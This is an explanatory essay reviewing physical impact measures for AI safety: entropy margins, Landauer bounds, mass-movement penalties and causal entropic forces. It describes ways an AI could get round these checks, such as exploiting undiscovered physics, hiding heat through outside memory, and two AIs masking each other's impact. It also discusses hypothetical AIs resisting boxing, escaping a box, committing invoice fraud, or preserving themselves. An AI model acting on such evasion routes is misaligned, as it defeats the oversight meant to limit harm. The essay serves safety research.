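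Because δ limits a rate, the designer has to choose a period over which to average it. A ten-kilogram pail dropped one metre releases 98 joules in perhaps a thousandth of a second, a rate of 98,000 watts. Applied at every instant, the kettle's margin would forbid dropping the pail. Averaged over ten seconds, it would allow a rifle shot, and even averaged over one second it would allow a pistol shot of about 500 joules. Like a power cap, the margin also does not limit the total. An extra two kilowatts all year would come to 63 billion joules, about four fifths as much as the house fire.

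The designer might take the whole Earth as the region, hoping to catch larger disasters. Most of the energy in the table becomes heat at roughly the temperature of the Earth's surface and atmosphere, so comparing watts gives roughly the same ratios as comparing entropy production.

| Flow | Power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One kettle | 2 × 10³ W | 2 kW |
| Everyone's metabolism | 8 × 10¹¹ W | 8 billion people at 100 W |
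| Human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ W | about 600 exajoules a year |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W | 1,361 W per square metre on the Earth's disc, 70% absorbed |

All human energy use is about one six-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and human metabolism is about one part in 150,000. If everyone died, the planet's entropy production would therefore change by less than 0.02%, and a worldwide margin would have to be narrower than that to detect human extinction. The loss from metabolism might be close to zero in the long run, since other organisms would eat the food. For comparison, if clouds or ice reflected an extra 0.1% of incoming sunlight, the Earth would absorb about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ fewer watts, eight or nine times all human energy use.

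Fowler's conjecture holds up well for disasters that consist of rebuilding the planet, because no such plan could fit within a margin suited to household chores. Converting the top metre of the world's land would take 16 trillion years within the kettle's margin, and about 1,600 years even with all the power humanity now uses.

An entropy limit works much less well against disasters that rely on energy already present in the victims. A virus uses the metabolism of the people it infects, and a laboratory that grows one needs little more heat than its freezers and incubators give off. A factory that smelts a tonne of aluminium an hour draws about 14 million watts, as much as 7,000 kettles. A safe margin, like a safe energy cap, requires every permitted task to use less energy than the disaster that needs the least, so no such margin exists between smelting aluminium and causing a pandemic.

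### What counts as the same state

In general, the amount of entropy in a system depends on how someone has chosen to describe the system. This complicates Fowler's claim that the change in entropy production is "potentially an objectively measurable quantity", although nobody would dispute a measurement of it for a kettle.

The reason is in Ludwig Boltzmann's formula,

$$S = k \log W$$

where $k$ is a constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and $W$ is the number (strictly, the volume) of microscopic states that fit the description. A description of a gas might give its temperature, pressure and volume, while a microscopic state specifies the position and velocity of every atom. Coarse-graining is the step of treating many microscopic states as one because they look alike in the variables chosen.

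Observers can correctly assign different entropies to the same tray of a hundred coins, depending on what they record. If one records only that fifty are heads, about 10²⁹ arrangements fit, and the entropy is 66.8$k$. If another records that there are 25 heads on each half of the tray, fewer arrangements fit, and the entropy is 64.9$k$. If a third records every coin, only one arrangement fits, and the entropy is zero.

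The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that this is also true of real substances. *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (Jaynes, 1965) gives the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt. An experimenter might work with its temperature and pressure, or with its temperature, strain and electric polarisation. The entropy is a different function in each case, so Jaynes thought it meaningless to ask for the crystal's entropy without saying which variables define its state.

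Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, went further by imagining that argon comes in two kinds that behave identically, except that one dissolves in an undiscovered element, Whifnium. Before the discovery, a chemist who lets two samples of argon mix calculates no change in entropy and makes only correct predictions. After the discovery, a chemist can separate the kinds, and calculates that mixing one mole of each produces $2R\log 2$, or 11.5 joules per kelvin, of entropy, where $R$ is the gas constant. Yet every atom may follow exactly the same path in both cases.

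The 11.5 joules per kelvin corresponds to work that only the later chemist can extract. With one piston of Whifnium and another made of an element that lets only the other kind of argon through, that chemist could mix the gases slowly and get about 3,500 joules of work at 300 kelvin. For Jaynes, entropy measures how much work someone can reliably extract by controlling a given set of variables, so it depends on which variables are in the set. He contrasted it with energy and mass, which he considered real properties of the microscopic state.

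Jaynes replied to the objection that this makes entropy subjective by saying that the number of fish a person catches is an objective fact, even though it depends on how much that person knows about fish. His reply seems right, since two inspectors who agree on the variables will measure the same entropy production. But somebody has to choose those variables first, and a cap on joules requires no such choice.

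Some physicists would dispute part of this. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) argues that Boltzmann's entropy is defined for an individual system and is the one that matches thermodynamic entropy away from equilibrium. On this view, entropy depends less on what an observer knows, but it still requires dividing microscopic states into groups, since $W$ counts the states in a group. *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* explicitly defines both entropy and entropy production on states that someone has already coarse-grained.

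The choice is especially awkward for a very capable agent. Josiah Willard Gibbs's formula for entropy,

$$S_G = -k\int w \log w \, d\tau$$

uses the full probability distribution $w$ over the positions and velocities of all the particles, with the integral taken over every possible arrangement. As Jaynes points out in his 1965 paper, $S_G$ stays constant while an isolated system evolves. If an agent tracked the whole distribution exactly and applied this formula to a sealed region, it would calculate zero entropy production for a kettle, a house fire or a bomb. Physicists sometimes recover an increase by averaging the distribution over small cells. Jaynes disliked this, because the increase then comes from the averaging and not from anything in the gas. His own remedy was to define entropy by the quantities that experimenters measure and control.

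A designer could adopt that remedy by writing a fixed list of variables into the rule, such as temperature, pressure, volume and chemical composition. This would make the measure reproducible and keep the agent from redefining entropy to suit itself. However, Jaynes also described how someone who controls a variable missing from the list can make entropy appear to fall. In the argon story, an inspector who had never heard of Whifnium would see heat from the room turn into work, with nothing else changed. An agent that discovered new physics could use such a process to offset entropy it had produced elsewhere, and the inspector's total would still appear to be within the limit.

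Adding variables that people care about would not help much. The designer could record whether a vase is whole or in pieces, but even if describing where a hundred fragments landed took 5,000 bits, the extra entropy would be about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per kelvin. The heat from the fall produces more than 10¹⁷ times as much. Erasing a terabyte of hospital records changes the entropy of the disk by at most 8 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per kelvin, and a boiling kettle produces more than that in a tiny fraction of a second.

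### Heat as a limit on computation

Fowler suggested another use for entropy production, in which an inspector would measure the entropy an agent produces while it searches for a plan, and from this calculate the largest number of steps the search could have taken. This doesn't involve the region or the counterfactual. Fowler thinks the bound would hold whatever technology the agent ran on.

The idea rests on Landauer's principle. A bit of memory that might hold 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves one. Its entropy falls by $k \log 2$, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, which at temperature $T$ means heat of at least

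$$Q = kT\log 2$$

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy dissipated in erasing one bit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. Takahashi and Hayashi give the inverse as about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) derives a similar minimum, in both energy and entropy, for a system that answers queries. This minimum applies only to logically irreversible computation, in which the output does not determine the input.

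If each step of a search erases at least one bit, an agent that has given off one joule of heat has taken at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ steps. Fowler admits that this is many orders of magnitude above what today's computers achieve. Takahashi and Hayashi use a figure of 2.5 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per joule for graphics processors, so the limit allows 1.4 billion bit erasures for each operation on such a chip.

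The gap makes the bound nearly useless for controlling existing machines. Suppose the inspector limits an agent to 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Today's chips could do 5 × 10¹² operations a second on that. A machine at the Landauer limit that erased 64 bits per operation could do about 10²⁰, a thousand times the upper estimate of 10¹⁷ for the brain. A heat reading can therefore rule out only computation above 10²⁰ operations a second, which hardly anyone would worry about. An inspector who knew which chips the agent used could make a much tighter estimate, but it would not hold for every technology.

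Fowler also says that limiting the number of steps limits the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the search pushes towards its goal. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives a way to measure this pressure in bits. It counts how many halvings it takes to get from 1 to the probability that a random choice would do at least as well as the result. A one-in-a-trillion result scores about 40 bits.

For a blind search, which tries options without learning from them, each doubling of the number of tries adds one bit. A kilowatt-hour of heat allows at most about 10²⁷ tries, or 90 bits, and a billion kilowatt-hours allows 120 bits. So a very large cut in the heat budget would only slightly reduce the most a blind search could achieve.

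A search that learns from each attempt can do much better. A lock with a hundred switches and only one setting that opens it is a 100-bit target. Trying every setting would take about 1.3 × 10³⁰ attempts and at least 3.6 billion joules. If a light showed whether each switch was correct, a hundred attempts would be enough, and at the Landauer limit these could use 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. To bound how far an agent can optimise from its number of steps, an inspector therefore also needs to know how much the agent learns from each step.

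The link between heat and computation has another gap, because Landauer's principle sets a minimum heat for erasing memory but not for filling it. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that an agent can acquire information while giving off as little heat as one likes, if the accounting leaves out fresh memory supplied from outside. Their construction starts with $n$ memory bits set to 0 and $n$ bits of the environment that the agent wants to know. For each pair, the agent flips the memory bit if the environment's bit is 1, which leaves a perfect copy in memory. Repeating the flips would undo the copying, so the operation is reversible and has no minimum heat.

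The agent can do this only until it runs out of blank memory. It must then erase the used bits, which releases at least $kT\log 2$ of heat per bit, or get new ones that somebody else has blanked. An inspector who measures only the heat leaving the agent's room will miss any heat released by an outside supplier. Counting the supplier's heat restores the Landauer limit, which is why Takahashi and Hayashi require the accounting boundary to include any memory prepared outside. They add that the heat from copying approaches zero only as the copying becomes infinitely slow, so also limiting the agent's time would leave it less room to exploit this.

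## Counting the matter an agent moves

Jaynes treated mass, like energy, as a real property of the microscopic state, so a limit on the matter an agent moves should avoid the choice of variables that entropy requires. Two inspectors with good scales will agree on an object's mass, but they may disagree about how far the agent has moved it, because nobody knows where most atoms are or where they would have been under the null action.

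### Two scores for a loose molecule

Arbital begins with a simpler rule, that the agent should affect as few variables as possible. The rule fails because every event has some effect on every later event. The gravitational ripples from a twitched thumb will eventually push, very slightly, on atoms on the other side of the galaxy. Every action therefore gets the same maximum penalty, so the penalty doesn't affect which one the agent picks.

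The designer might instead measure how far things move. Arbital considers adding up the expected movement of all atoms "relative to their mean expected positions" under the null action. Let $x_i$ be the position of atom $i$ if the agent carries out its plan, and $\bar{x}_i$ the atom's mean position if the agent does nothing. The wording fits two formulas, which give quite different results:

$$R_{\text{spread}} = \sum_i E\,|x_i - \bar{x}_i| \qquad\qquad R_{\text{shift}} = \sum_i \big|E[x_i] - \bar{x}_i\big|$$

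The spread score is the average distance between the atom and its old mean position, and the shift score is the distance between its old and new mean positions.

If we count only movement along a room of length $L$, a loose air molecule is eventually equally likely to be anywhere, so its mean position is the middle. Its distance from the middle lies between 0 and $L/2$ and averages $L/4$, so an agent that does nothing has a spread score of $L/4$ for this molecule. A room five metres long might hold 60 kilograms of air. When distance is multiplied by mass, that air adds 75 kilogram-metres to the agent's score, as much as carrying a one-kilogram vase 75 metres.

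The designer could subtract the score for doing nothing, but the result could then fall below zero. If the agent pins every molecule to the middle of the room, the spread score falls from $L/4$ to zero, so the agent gains by holding things still. It could also suffocate anyone inside by pressing all the air into a thin sheet a quarter of the way along the room. Every molecule would then be $L/4$ from the middle, which gives the same score as doing nothing.

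The shift score is zero if the agent does nothing, which is an improvement. But it is also zero if the agent moves matter so unpredictably that its mean position stays the same. Suppose the agent breaks a bottle of poison gas in the middle of a room. Each molecule may now be anywhere in the room, but its mean position is still the middle, so the agent's score is zero.

Arbital also gives a more general formula, the expected distance between the outcome of the plan and the outcome of the null action. If the agent simulates the two outcomes independently, the loose molecule's two positions are on average $L/3$ apart, so the formula gives an impact of $L/3$ even when the plan is to do nothing. To get zero, the agent has to use the same chance events in both simulations.

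### Earth mover's distance

These formulas all follow individual atoms, which is more detail than anybody wants. If two oxygen molecules change places, nobody could tell. The earth mover's distance ignores such swaps. It is the smallest total of mass times distance that would turn one arrangement of matter into another, and it goes back to a problem about moving soil that the French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed in 1781:

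$$D = \min_{q} \sum_{j,k} q_{jk}\, d_{jk}$$

Here $q_{jk}$ is the mass taken from place $j$ to place $k$, $d_{jk}$ is the distance between them, and the minimum is over all ways of producing the new arrangement. The table gives the scores for a gas in the room, in metres per molecule.

| Case | Spread score | Shift score | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves loose air alone | $L/4$ | 0 | 0 |
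| The agent pins the air to the middle | 0 | 0 | $L/4$ |
| The agent pins the air a quarter of the way along | $L/4$ | $L/4$ | $5L/16$ |
| The agent pins the air to an end wall | $L/2$ | $L/2$ | $L/2$ |
| The agent breaks a bottle of gas in the middle | $L/4$ | 0 | $L/4$ |

The earth mover's distance is the only one of the three measures that gives zero for leaving the air alone and a positive value for every other row. But it compares two arrangements at a single moment, so a lorry that runs somebody over and drives back to its garage adds almost nothing to the distance.

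The designer also has to decide which pieces of matter are interchangeable. If only mass counts, an agent could swap a kilogram of salt in a kitchen for a kilogram of arsenic from a shop and score zero, because each place holds a kilogram before and after. If the measure scores each chemical separately and the shop is a kilometre away, the swap scores 2,000 kilogram-metres, but so would swapping the salt for sugar from the same shop. The designer therefore still has to choose variables, and choosing them well requires knowing what matters to people.

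### Every act moves the atmosphere

The air outside the room is a bigger problem. Armstrong described it in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), a forum post that asked for help in making impact measures rigorous. If the plant in his back garden had been of another species, it would have interacted differently with the particles around it. The differences would have grown and spread over the whole planet, and within eight minutes the atoms in the sun would have been in different positions. Thinking of the wrong name for the plant would also have changed the atoms' positions.

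A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* suggested starting with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The AI would control a block of five cells by five. The designer would run the game with and without the AI and compare the boards. Influence can spread one cell per step in every direction, so after 100 steps the AI could have affected 205 × 205 = 42,025 cells. On a busy board, the number of cells that differ probably depends more on how long the game has run than on what the AI was trying to do.

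The Earth's atmosphere weighs about 5.1 × 10¹⁸ kilograms. Because weather is chaotic, any act eventually changes where all of this air goes, and winds mix it around the globe within a year or two. Two random points on the globe are on average 10,000 kilometres apart. If the measure follows each molecule, nearly every act therefore has an eventual impact of about 5 × 10²⁵ kilogram-metres, whether the agent bakes a loaf or starts a war. (The spread score is stranger still. A molecule that might be anywhere in the atmosphere has its mean position at the centre of the Earth, so the air is always about 6,400 kilometres from where it should be.)

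This ruins the penalty formula $U = u - \mu R$. If the task score $u$ runs from 0 to 1, the weight $\mu$ has to be below 2 × 10⁻²⁶ per kilogram-metre for the agent to do anything at all. With so small a weight, digging up the top metre of all the world's land, 2 × 10¹⁷ kilograms, and dropping it a metre away would add at most 4 × 10⁻⁹ to the penalty. The agent would therefore do it to raise its task score by 10⁻⁸.

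Harm done through the weather adds even less to the count, because the air molecules were all going to end up somewhere else anyway, whether or not the agent directed them. Arbital's examples are an agent deliberately causing a hurricane in some area and destroying a target with lightning.

The earth mover's distance reduces the problem, since mixing air with air adds nothing to the score. But two unrelated weather patterns still have high and low pressure in different places. If turning one into the other means moving half a percent of the air 1,000 kilometres, the score is 2.5 × 10²² kilogram-metres. That is 2,000 times lower than before but still more than 100,000 times the score for digging up the land. Fowler's reply to the chaos objection, that a rough total will do, doesn't help much here because this total is mostly weather. Leaving air out of the count would remove the weather, but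 it would also let the agent pump the oxygen out of a building without adding to its score.

Arbital also warns that the penalty could work as intended in training but fail later. A weak AI might model the world with only a few causal links, so that most of its actions seem to leave most things alone. Once it learns enough physics to see that every action changes everything, it would behave as though it had no penalty, possibly when it is already too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

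### The 2012 exchange on butterfly effects

Armstrong's way around chaos was to compare forecasts instead of outcomes. The AI sorts possible worlds into groups $W$ of similar ones, estimates how likely each group is if it acts, estimates how likely the group is if it doesn't, and only then subtracts:

$$R = \sum_W \big|P(W \mid \text{act}) - P(W \mid \text{no act})\big|$$

Suppose a hurricane is about to strike one of a hundred stretches of coast, each with a 1% chance. If the AI's action disturbs the weather, the hurricane will almost certainly strike a different stretch than it would have otherwise. But each stretch still has a 1% chance, so every term is zero. Armstrong warned against having the AI estimate the difference directly, because it would then know that some hurricane had moved, even without knowing where, and count a large impact.

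In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that any such measure would lead the AI to deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale, to cancel butterfly effects and return the world to the path it would have taken without the AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped with the post, answered that the AI can always do nothing, so if the task score can't exceed 1, the AI will never accept a penalty above 1. The designer then needs a measure that reliably gives massive nanotechnology a penalty of at least 1 and gives some useful action a smaller penalty.

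Yudkowsky thought this did not address the butterfly effect, because even in a sealed box, a different pattern of transistor firings has tiny physical effects that spread and grow. Christiano replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs. Moving electrons differently may change the world a great deal, but it hardly changes the probability that the AI assigns to any particular statement about the world.

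Yudkowsky then imagined someone asking a question-answering AI whether a certain program ever halts. The AI answers yes, the person sneezes on seeing the word, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. Realising this, the AI breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

Christiano's answer was that the AI could not realise this. He modelled the hurricane as depending on whether an odd or even number of a million small events occur, the sneeze being one of them. If event $i$ has probability $p_i$ and the events are independent, the chance of an odd number is

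$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\prod_i (1 - 2p_i)$$

If any one event is a fair coin toss, the product is zero, and the hurricane has a 50% chance with or without the sneeze. Learning about the sneeze also tells the AI almost nothing if it is 99% sure of each of just a thousand other events. The product of their factors is then at most 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ in size, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the chance of a hurricane changes by at most about two in a billion.

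A commenter called wedrifid sided with Yudkowsky, arguing that the sneeze does prevent the hurricane in the universe as it actually is, and that the 50% only reflects somebody's ignorance. That is true but seems beside the point, because Christiano's penalty is defined on what the AI believes. Wedrifid's better contribution was an example that doesn't involve chaos. The answer about the program proves a theorem, which leads to an advance in applied physics and then to a new technology for producing energy. The AI can foresee all of this, and also that refusing to answer would reveal how important the answer is. Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid and said that in his own version, the answer would cause a researcher to break up with a partner, and the AI would go to great lengths to reunite them.

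Christiano's defence was to have the AI care only about the world outside its box during the next hour. After thirty minutes its operators would destroy everything in the box except one stored answer, which they would read once the hour was up. Yudkowsky asked whether this was just an AI that cares about one hour, writes a short output and then gets blown up, since the impact measure seemed to add no safety. Christiano largely agreed. He had argued only that electron shuffling was no objection, and he doubted that a more general notion of low impact would work.

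On that narrow question Christiano seems to have been right. Unpredictable weather swamps the atom-by-atom sum but not a measure that compares forecasts. However, a forecast measure gives little weight to harm that the agent can't foresee in detail. One question raised on Arbital is whether it would be acceptable to release environmental poisons as long as you don't know who gets hurt. Under a forecast measure, the answer depends on the grouping. If the groups record the total number of people poisoned, the release counts. If they record only which named people fall ill, it may count for little, because each person's chance of falling ill may barely change.

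The forum discussion *You can't predict a game of pinball* includes the point that a chaotic system is extremely sensitive at certain crossings and must therefore be very insensitive elsewhere. Someone who can locate the crossings can steer the system with small pushes. An agent that did this to a storm would know what it was doing, so its forecasts would change and a measure based on those forecasts would count the storm, but the sum over atoms would be the same as for an accidental storm.

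### When the agent's physics changes

The atom-movement measure is a sum over the atoms in the agent's model of the world. If the agent comes to model the world as quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, its model no longer contains any atoms. The sum is then zero for every plan, so every plan counts as harmless.

Arbital suggests fixing this with a notion of distance that works in any model the agent might adopt. It would measure the movement of atoms in a model made of atoms, the movement of quarks in a model made of quarks, and roughly the motion of particles in a model made of quantum fields. It should also work for chess positions or blocks in a simulated world, so that designers could watch low-impact behaviour during early development. Arbital says this already sounds nontrivial, and nobody in the exchange under Armstrong's post offered a way to write it down.

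Even when weighted by mass, the measure can depend on how the agent models matter. The three quarks in a proton have only about 1% of its mass, and the rest comes from the energy of their motion and of the fields that bind them. If an agent replaced a sum over atoms with a sum over quarks, each with its own mass, the score for carrying a brick across a yard would fall about a hundredfold, and a fixed cap would allow about a hundred times as many bricks. Scales at a gate avoid this problem because their reading doesn't depend on the agent's model, but they only measure what goes through the gate.

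### A harbour and a spore

If somebody solved all of these problems, the agent would have a reliable count of mass times distance that leaves out the weather. The table applies that count to some ordinary work and some disasters. Each figure covers only the matter named in its row.

| Action | Mass × distance (kg·m) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Digging up the top metre of the world's land | 2 × 10¹⁷ | moved 1 m |
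| Working a quarry | 2 × 10¹³ | a million tonnes of stone, taken 20 km |
| Dredging a harbour | 1.5 × 10¹³ | a million cubic metres of mud at 1.5 tonnes each, taken 10 km |
| Everyone on Earth dropping dead | 4 × 10¹¹ | 8 billion people at 50 kg, falling up to 1 m |
| Filling the cauldron | 2,000 | ten pails of 10 kg, carried 20 m |
| Sawing through an undersea cable | 0.0014 | 1.4 g of cable, falling 1 m |
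| Releasing one potato blight spore | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 billionths of a gram, blown 10 km |

As with energy, a cap on matter moved rules out rebuilding the planet. Moving the world's topsoil by a metre scores 10,000 times as much as running the quarry. Below that level, the measure ranks actions in nearly the reverse of the order anyone would want. A cap that allows the quarry also allows the death of everyone on Earth, which scores a fiftieth as much. A cap low enough to stop the saw would also forbid sliding a sheet of paper thirty centimetres across a desk, and the spore scores the same as moving a grain of salt one metre.

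Events like those in the last two rows have happened. A volcanic eruption broke Tonga's only international fibre cable in January 2022, and most of the country's internet service was out for about five weeks. Potato blight reached Ireland in 1845, and about a million people died in the famine that followed.

A defender of the measure could count the matter that the spore goes on to affect. If a million tonnes of potatoes rot in the fields instead of travelling ten kilometres to people's kitchens, the difference from the null action is about 10¹³ kilogram-metres, two thirds of the score for dredging the harbour. But an agent that grew an extra million tonnes and delivered them the same distance would get the same score as the blight.

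Comparing with the null action can also leave moved matter uncounted. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing that two AIs can hide each other's impact. Suppose two AI dredgers are clearing mud from the same harbour, and each would finish the job alone if the other stopped. Each scores almost nothing, because the other would have moved the same mud without it, even though together they clear the harbour.

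Arbital suggests a more modest use for an impact measure, sorting a plan's effects by size so that human operators can ask about the big ones. Sorting by mass would work for plans that are dangerous because of how much material they move, such as building a dam or digging a mine. For the harbour, the mud would top the list, while a few grams of foreign larvae in the dredger's ballast water, which might wipe out the local fishery, would rank near the bottom.

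## Other safety theories that use thermodynamic terms

Several AI safety papers use thermodynamics without giving the agent a budget in joules or kilograms. They use entropy or energy to describe how intelligent systems behave, and base their safety arguments on that description. Some of the quantities they use are physical, while others come from applying an equation or term from physics to goals or decisions.

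Two emails provide a simple test for all of these theories. Suppose an AI emails an accountant a genuine invoice for $50,000, and in a second case sends the same invoice with a thief's bank account number on it. Each email takes one 864-joule prompt to write, but a useful safety measure should give the second a worse score.

### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed that intelligent behaviour can come from a push towards having many possible futures. Where Boltzmann's entropy counts microscopic states, their causal path entropy depends on how many paths a system could take from its present state during the next $\tau$ seconds:

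$$S_c = -k\int \Pr(x \mid x_0)\,\ln \Pr(x \mid x_0)\, dx$$

Here $x_0$ is the present state, $x$ is a whole path starting from it, and the integral covers all such paths. The force is

$$F = T_c\,\nabla S_c$$

which pushes the system towards states with more varied futures. The "causal path temperature" $T_c$ sets the strength of the push.

In a made-up example, a robot moves along a corridor of five cells. Each second it steps left or right with equal probability, except in an end cell, where it can only step inward. Over three seconds, its path has an entropy of 1.5 bits if it starts in an end cell and 2.5 bits if it starts in the middle cell. The force therefore pushes it away from the ends.

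Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems under this force and gave none of them a goal. A particle in a box moved to the centre. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and balanced it, because a pole can easily move to any other position from upright. A disc too wide to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into the tube, which freed a third disc inside. Two discs in separate compartments pulled on a string together and brought an object within reach.

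Although $S_c$ has the same units as ordinary entropy, no instrument can measure it. The four systems showed interesting behaviour only when $kT_c$ was larger than the typical energy of the system, such as the energy needed to lift the pole. For a real pole weighing 100 grams and half a metre long, that energy is 0.49 joules, so $T_c$ would have to exceed $3.6 \times 10^{22}$ kelvin, compared with about 15 million kelvin at the centre of the sun. $T_c$ is a setting in a program. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent would estimate the force by simulating many futures in a learned model of its world.

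Kappen (2013) argued in *Comment* that the formula doesn't even produce the simpler results. If the random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, as in the published examples, the path entropy is the same from every starting state and the force is zero. In the corridor, the starting cell affects the path entropy only because the robot has one move in the end cells instead of two. If a step towards the wall left the robot where it was, every toss would have two outcomes, and the total would be three bits from any cell. Kappen allowed that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not the particle or the pole. Empowerment, a related measure from information theory, avoids this problem by counting only the variety that the agent's own actions can cause.

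The idea of keeping options open is plausible whether or not the formula holds up. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an AI can get better at maximising its utility by maximising its future options. This is a concern because people's choices can narrow those options. In io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross said that his theory predicts AIs "may be fundamentally antithetical to being boxed". In an early experiment, a simulated agent on a pogo stick found a way of bouncing that broke the simulation. Wissner-Gross said there was no universal answer yet to whether a superintelligence that maximised causal entropy would be friendly, but that cooperation could emerge where it opened more futures than competition did.

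In the example of the two invoices, the causal entropic force would favour the fraud if the thief's account belonged to the AI, because an extra $50,000 would give the AI more possible futures.

### Would a superintelligence value living things?

Núñez-Corrales and Jakobsson (2021) want to make a superintelligence safe without programming a theory of ethics into it, which they consider very difficult and risky. They assume that causal entropic forces are good general predictors of what such an agent will do. They argue that an agent that wants to keep its freedom of action should avoid working out the same answers repeatedly, and that living systems already contain good solutions to many problems. For example, a leaf turns sunlight into sugar, and an agent that destroyed all leaves might have to work out how to do that itself. They conclude that a safe superintelligence should find living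 organisms intrinsically valuable.

The conclusion seems too strong for the argument. If a leaf is useful because it contains an answer, it is valuable in the way a reference book is, and an agent might need only one copy. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, which fit in 775 megabytes at two bits each. An agent that wanted only the solutions in the genome could store that file and lose little if humans died out.

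Núñez-Corrales and Jakobsson give a partial answer by also having the agent seek information over the long term. Living things keep producing new information, so killing them would end the supply. But this gives the agent a reason only to keep some organisms alive, and perhaps to experiment on them, with no particular reason to treat them well. They also concede that a superintelligence would almost certainly replace the principles they propose, and claim only that these principles are more likely than the alternatives to lead to a safe outcome.

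The argument is conceptual, with no measurement or experiment to test it. It also doesn't distinguish between the two invoices, because a theft of $50,000 leaves every organism's solutions intact.

Tegmark (2014) argues in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that any goal relying on present human ideas could become undefined as an AI learns more. For example, an AI told to maximise the number of souls in heaven might learn that there are no souls. He thinks the only programmable goals sure to stay well defined are those stated in physical quantities, among which he includes causal entropy. But he sees no reason to believe that any of these would guarantee human survival. He argues that humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so an AI with an exact physical goal could probably do better by eliminating them.

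Tegmark discusses goals to maximise. A limit is less demanding, because it only has to rule out the disaster and need not make people part of the best possible outcome. It still has to restrict something that disasters have in common.

### Work per unit of information

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, works with quantities that are closer to ordinary physics. He defines intelligence as a ratio:

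$$\chi = \frac{W_{\text{causal}}}{I_{\text{irr}}}$$

The numerator is the free energy, in joules, that the environment uses up because the agent acted. Fagan adds up all the dissipation in the region that a light signal from the agent could reach, then subtracts what the total would have been if the agent were replaced by a passive object whose surface lets nothing in or out. The result excludes the energy dissipated by a storm that was coming anyway, but includes the dissipation from whatever the agent sets off. One of Fagan's examples is a single flipped bit that triggers a large automated action. For the match and the house, the numerator is about 80 billion joules.

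The denominator is the information the agent irreversibly processes, in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). Fagan extends Landauer's principle from heat to other conserved quantities such as angular momentum.

For safety, Fagan proposes a maximum rate for each quantity, in watts and in nats per second. He also wants the ratio $\chi$ to stay within a range that leaves the system spare capacity for correcting errors, and wants the system to recover its internal structure after a disturbance. He gives no values for these limits. They describe the conditions in which an intelligent system can stay stable, and he says they are "not proposed as software-level enforcement mechanisms".

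An inspector could use a machine's heat to put an upper bound on the denominator, as in Fowler's bound on search steps. For a server, a limit in nats per second would act much like a power cap. The numerator is as hard to measure as any other comparison with a world in which the agent did nothing, and clouds cause the same problem for it as for Fowler's entropy margin.

Fagan's simulations use stand-ins for both quantities. One compares how well a set of oscillators and an idealised digital counter tell frequencies apart. Both get every answer right, but the oscillators score as about a thousand times more efficient because the model adds a penalty for every register the counter resets. Experiments like this illustrate the ratio, but none tests whether the limits prevent harm.

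Fagan also argues that intelligent systems tend to preserve themselves, even without a programmed survival drive. A system that damages its own memory must rebuild it, which produces at least $\ln 2$ nats of entropy per bit and so lowers $\chi$. This is true, but the guaranteed minimum is tiny. Rebuilding a terabyte produces at least $5.5 \times 10^{12}$ nats, while the heat from one 864-joule prompt corresponds to about 40 billion times as much. In practice, retraining a lost model would use far more energy than the minimum, but then the reason for self-preservation is the cost of electricity, and the theorem adds little.

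The two invoices set off almost the same physical events. In each case, the accountant clicks a button and the bank's computers change some records. The free energy used is nearly identical, so $W_{\text{causal}}$ can't distinguish the invoices.

Another part of the theory could detect the theft. Fagan calls the coupling between two systems symbiotic if, compared with being separate, at least one can do more goal-directed work per nat of information it preserves and neither can do less. A company that has lost $50,000 can probably do less of what it wanted to do, so the fraud would count against the AI. But measuring joules and nats isn't enough to calculate this, because someone also has to say which work serves the company's goals.

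### Decision-energy

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, use energy as an analogy. Their "decision-energy density" for a person, institution or AI system is

$$\mathcal{E} = \lambda\,\iota\,\rho$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which it makes decisions, $\iota$ is their average impact, and $\rho$ is the number of places where each decision takes effect. They say openly that this is not a conserved physical quantity, and compare it to economists' use of "market power". It has no fixed unit. If impact is in dollars and the rate is per hour, the result is in dollars per hour.

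Their worry is that AI makes decisions cheap to produce and cheap to carry out, so organisations send more and more of them through the same system. Even a low error rate then adds up. If each action has an independent probability $p$ of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one loss in $N$ actions is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each action carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of causing harm, a million actions have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once. This is a good reason to care about how many actions an AI takes, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics.

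Shu and Wei therefore propose three limits on an AI. It should have no authority over irreversible decisions, it should have no direct control of critical resources, and its ability to expand its own powers should grow no faster than outside reviewers allow. They state a theorem that under these conditions the most powerful decision-maker remains human. Here they measure power as $\mathcal{E}$ times the fraction of decisions that take effect and that no one outside can reverse in substance.

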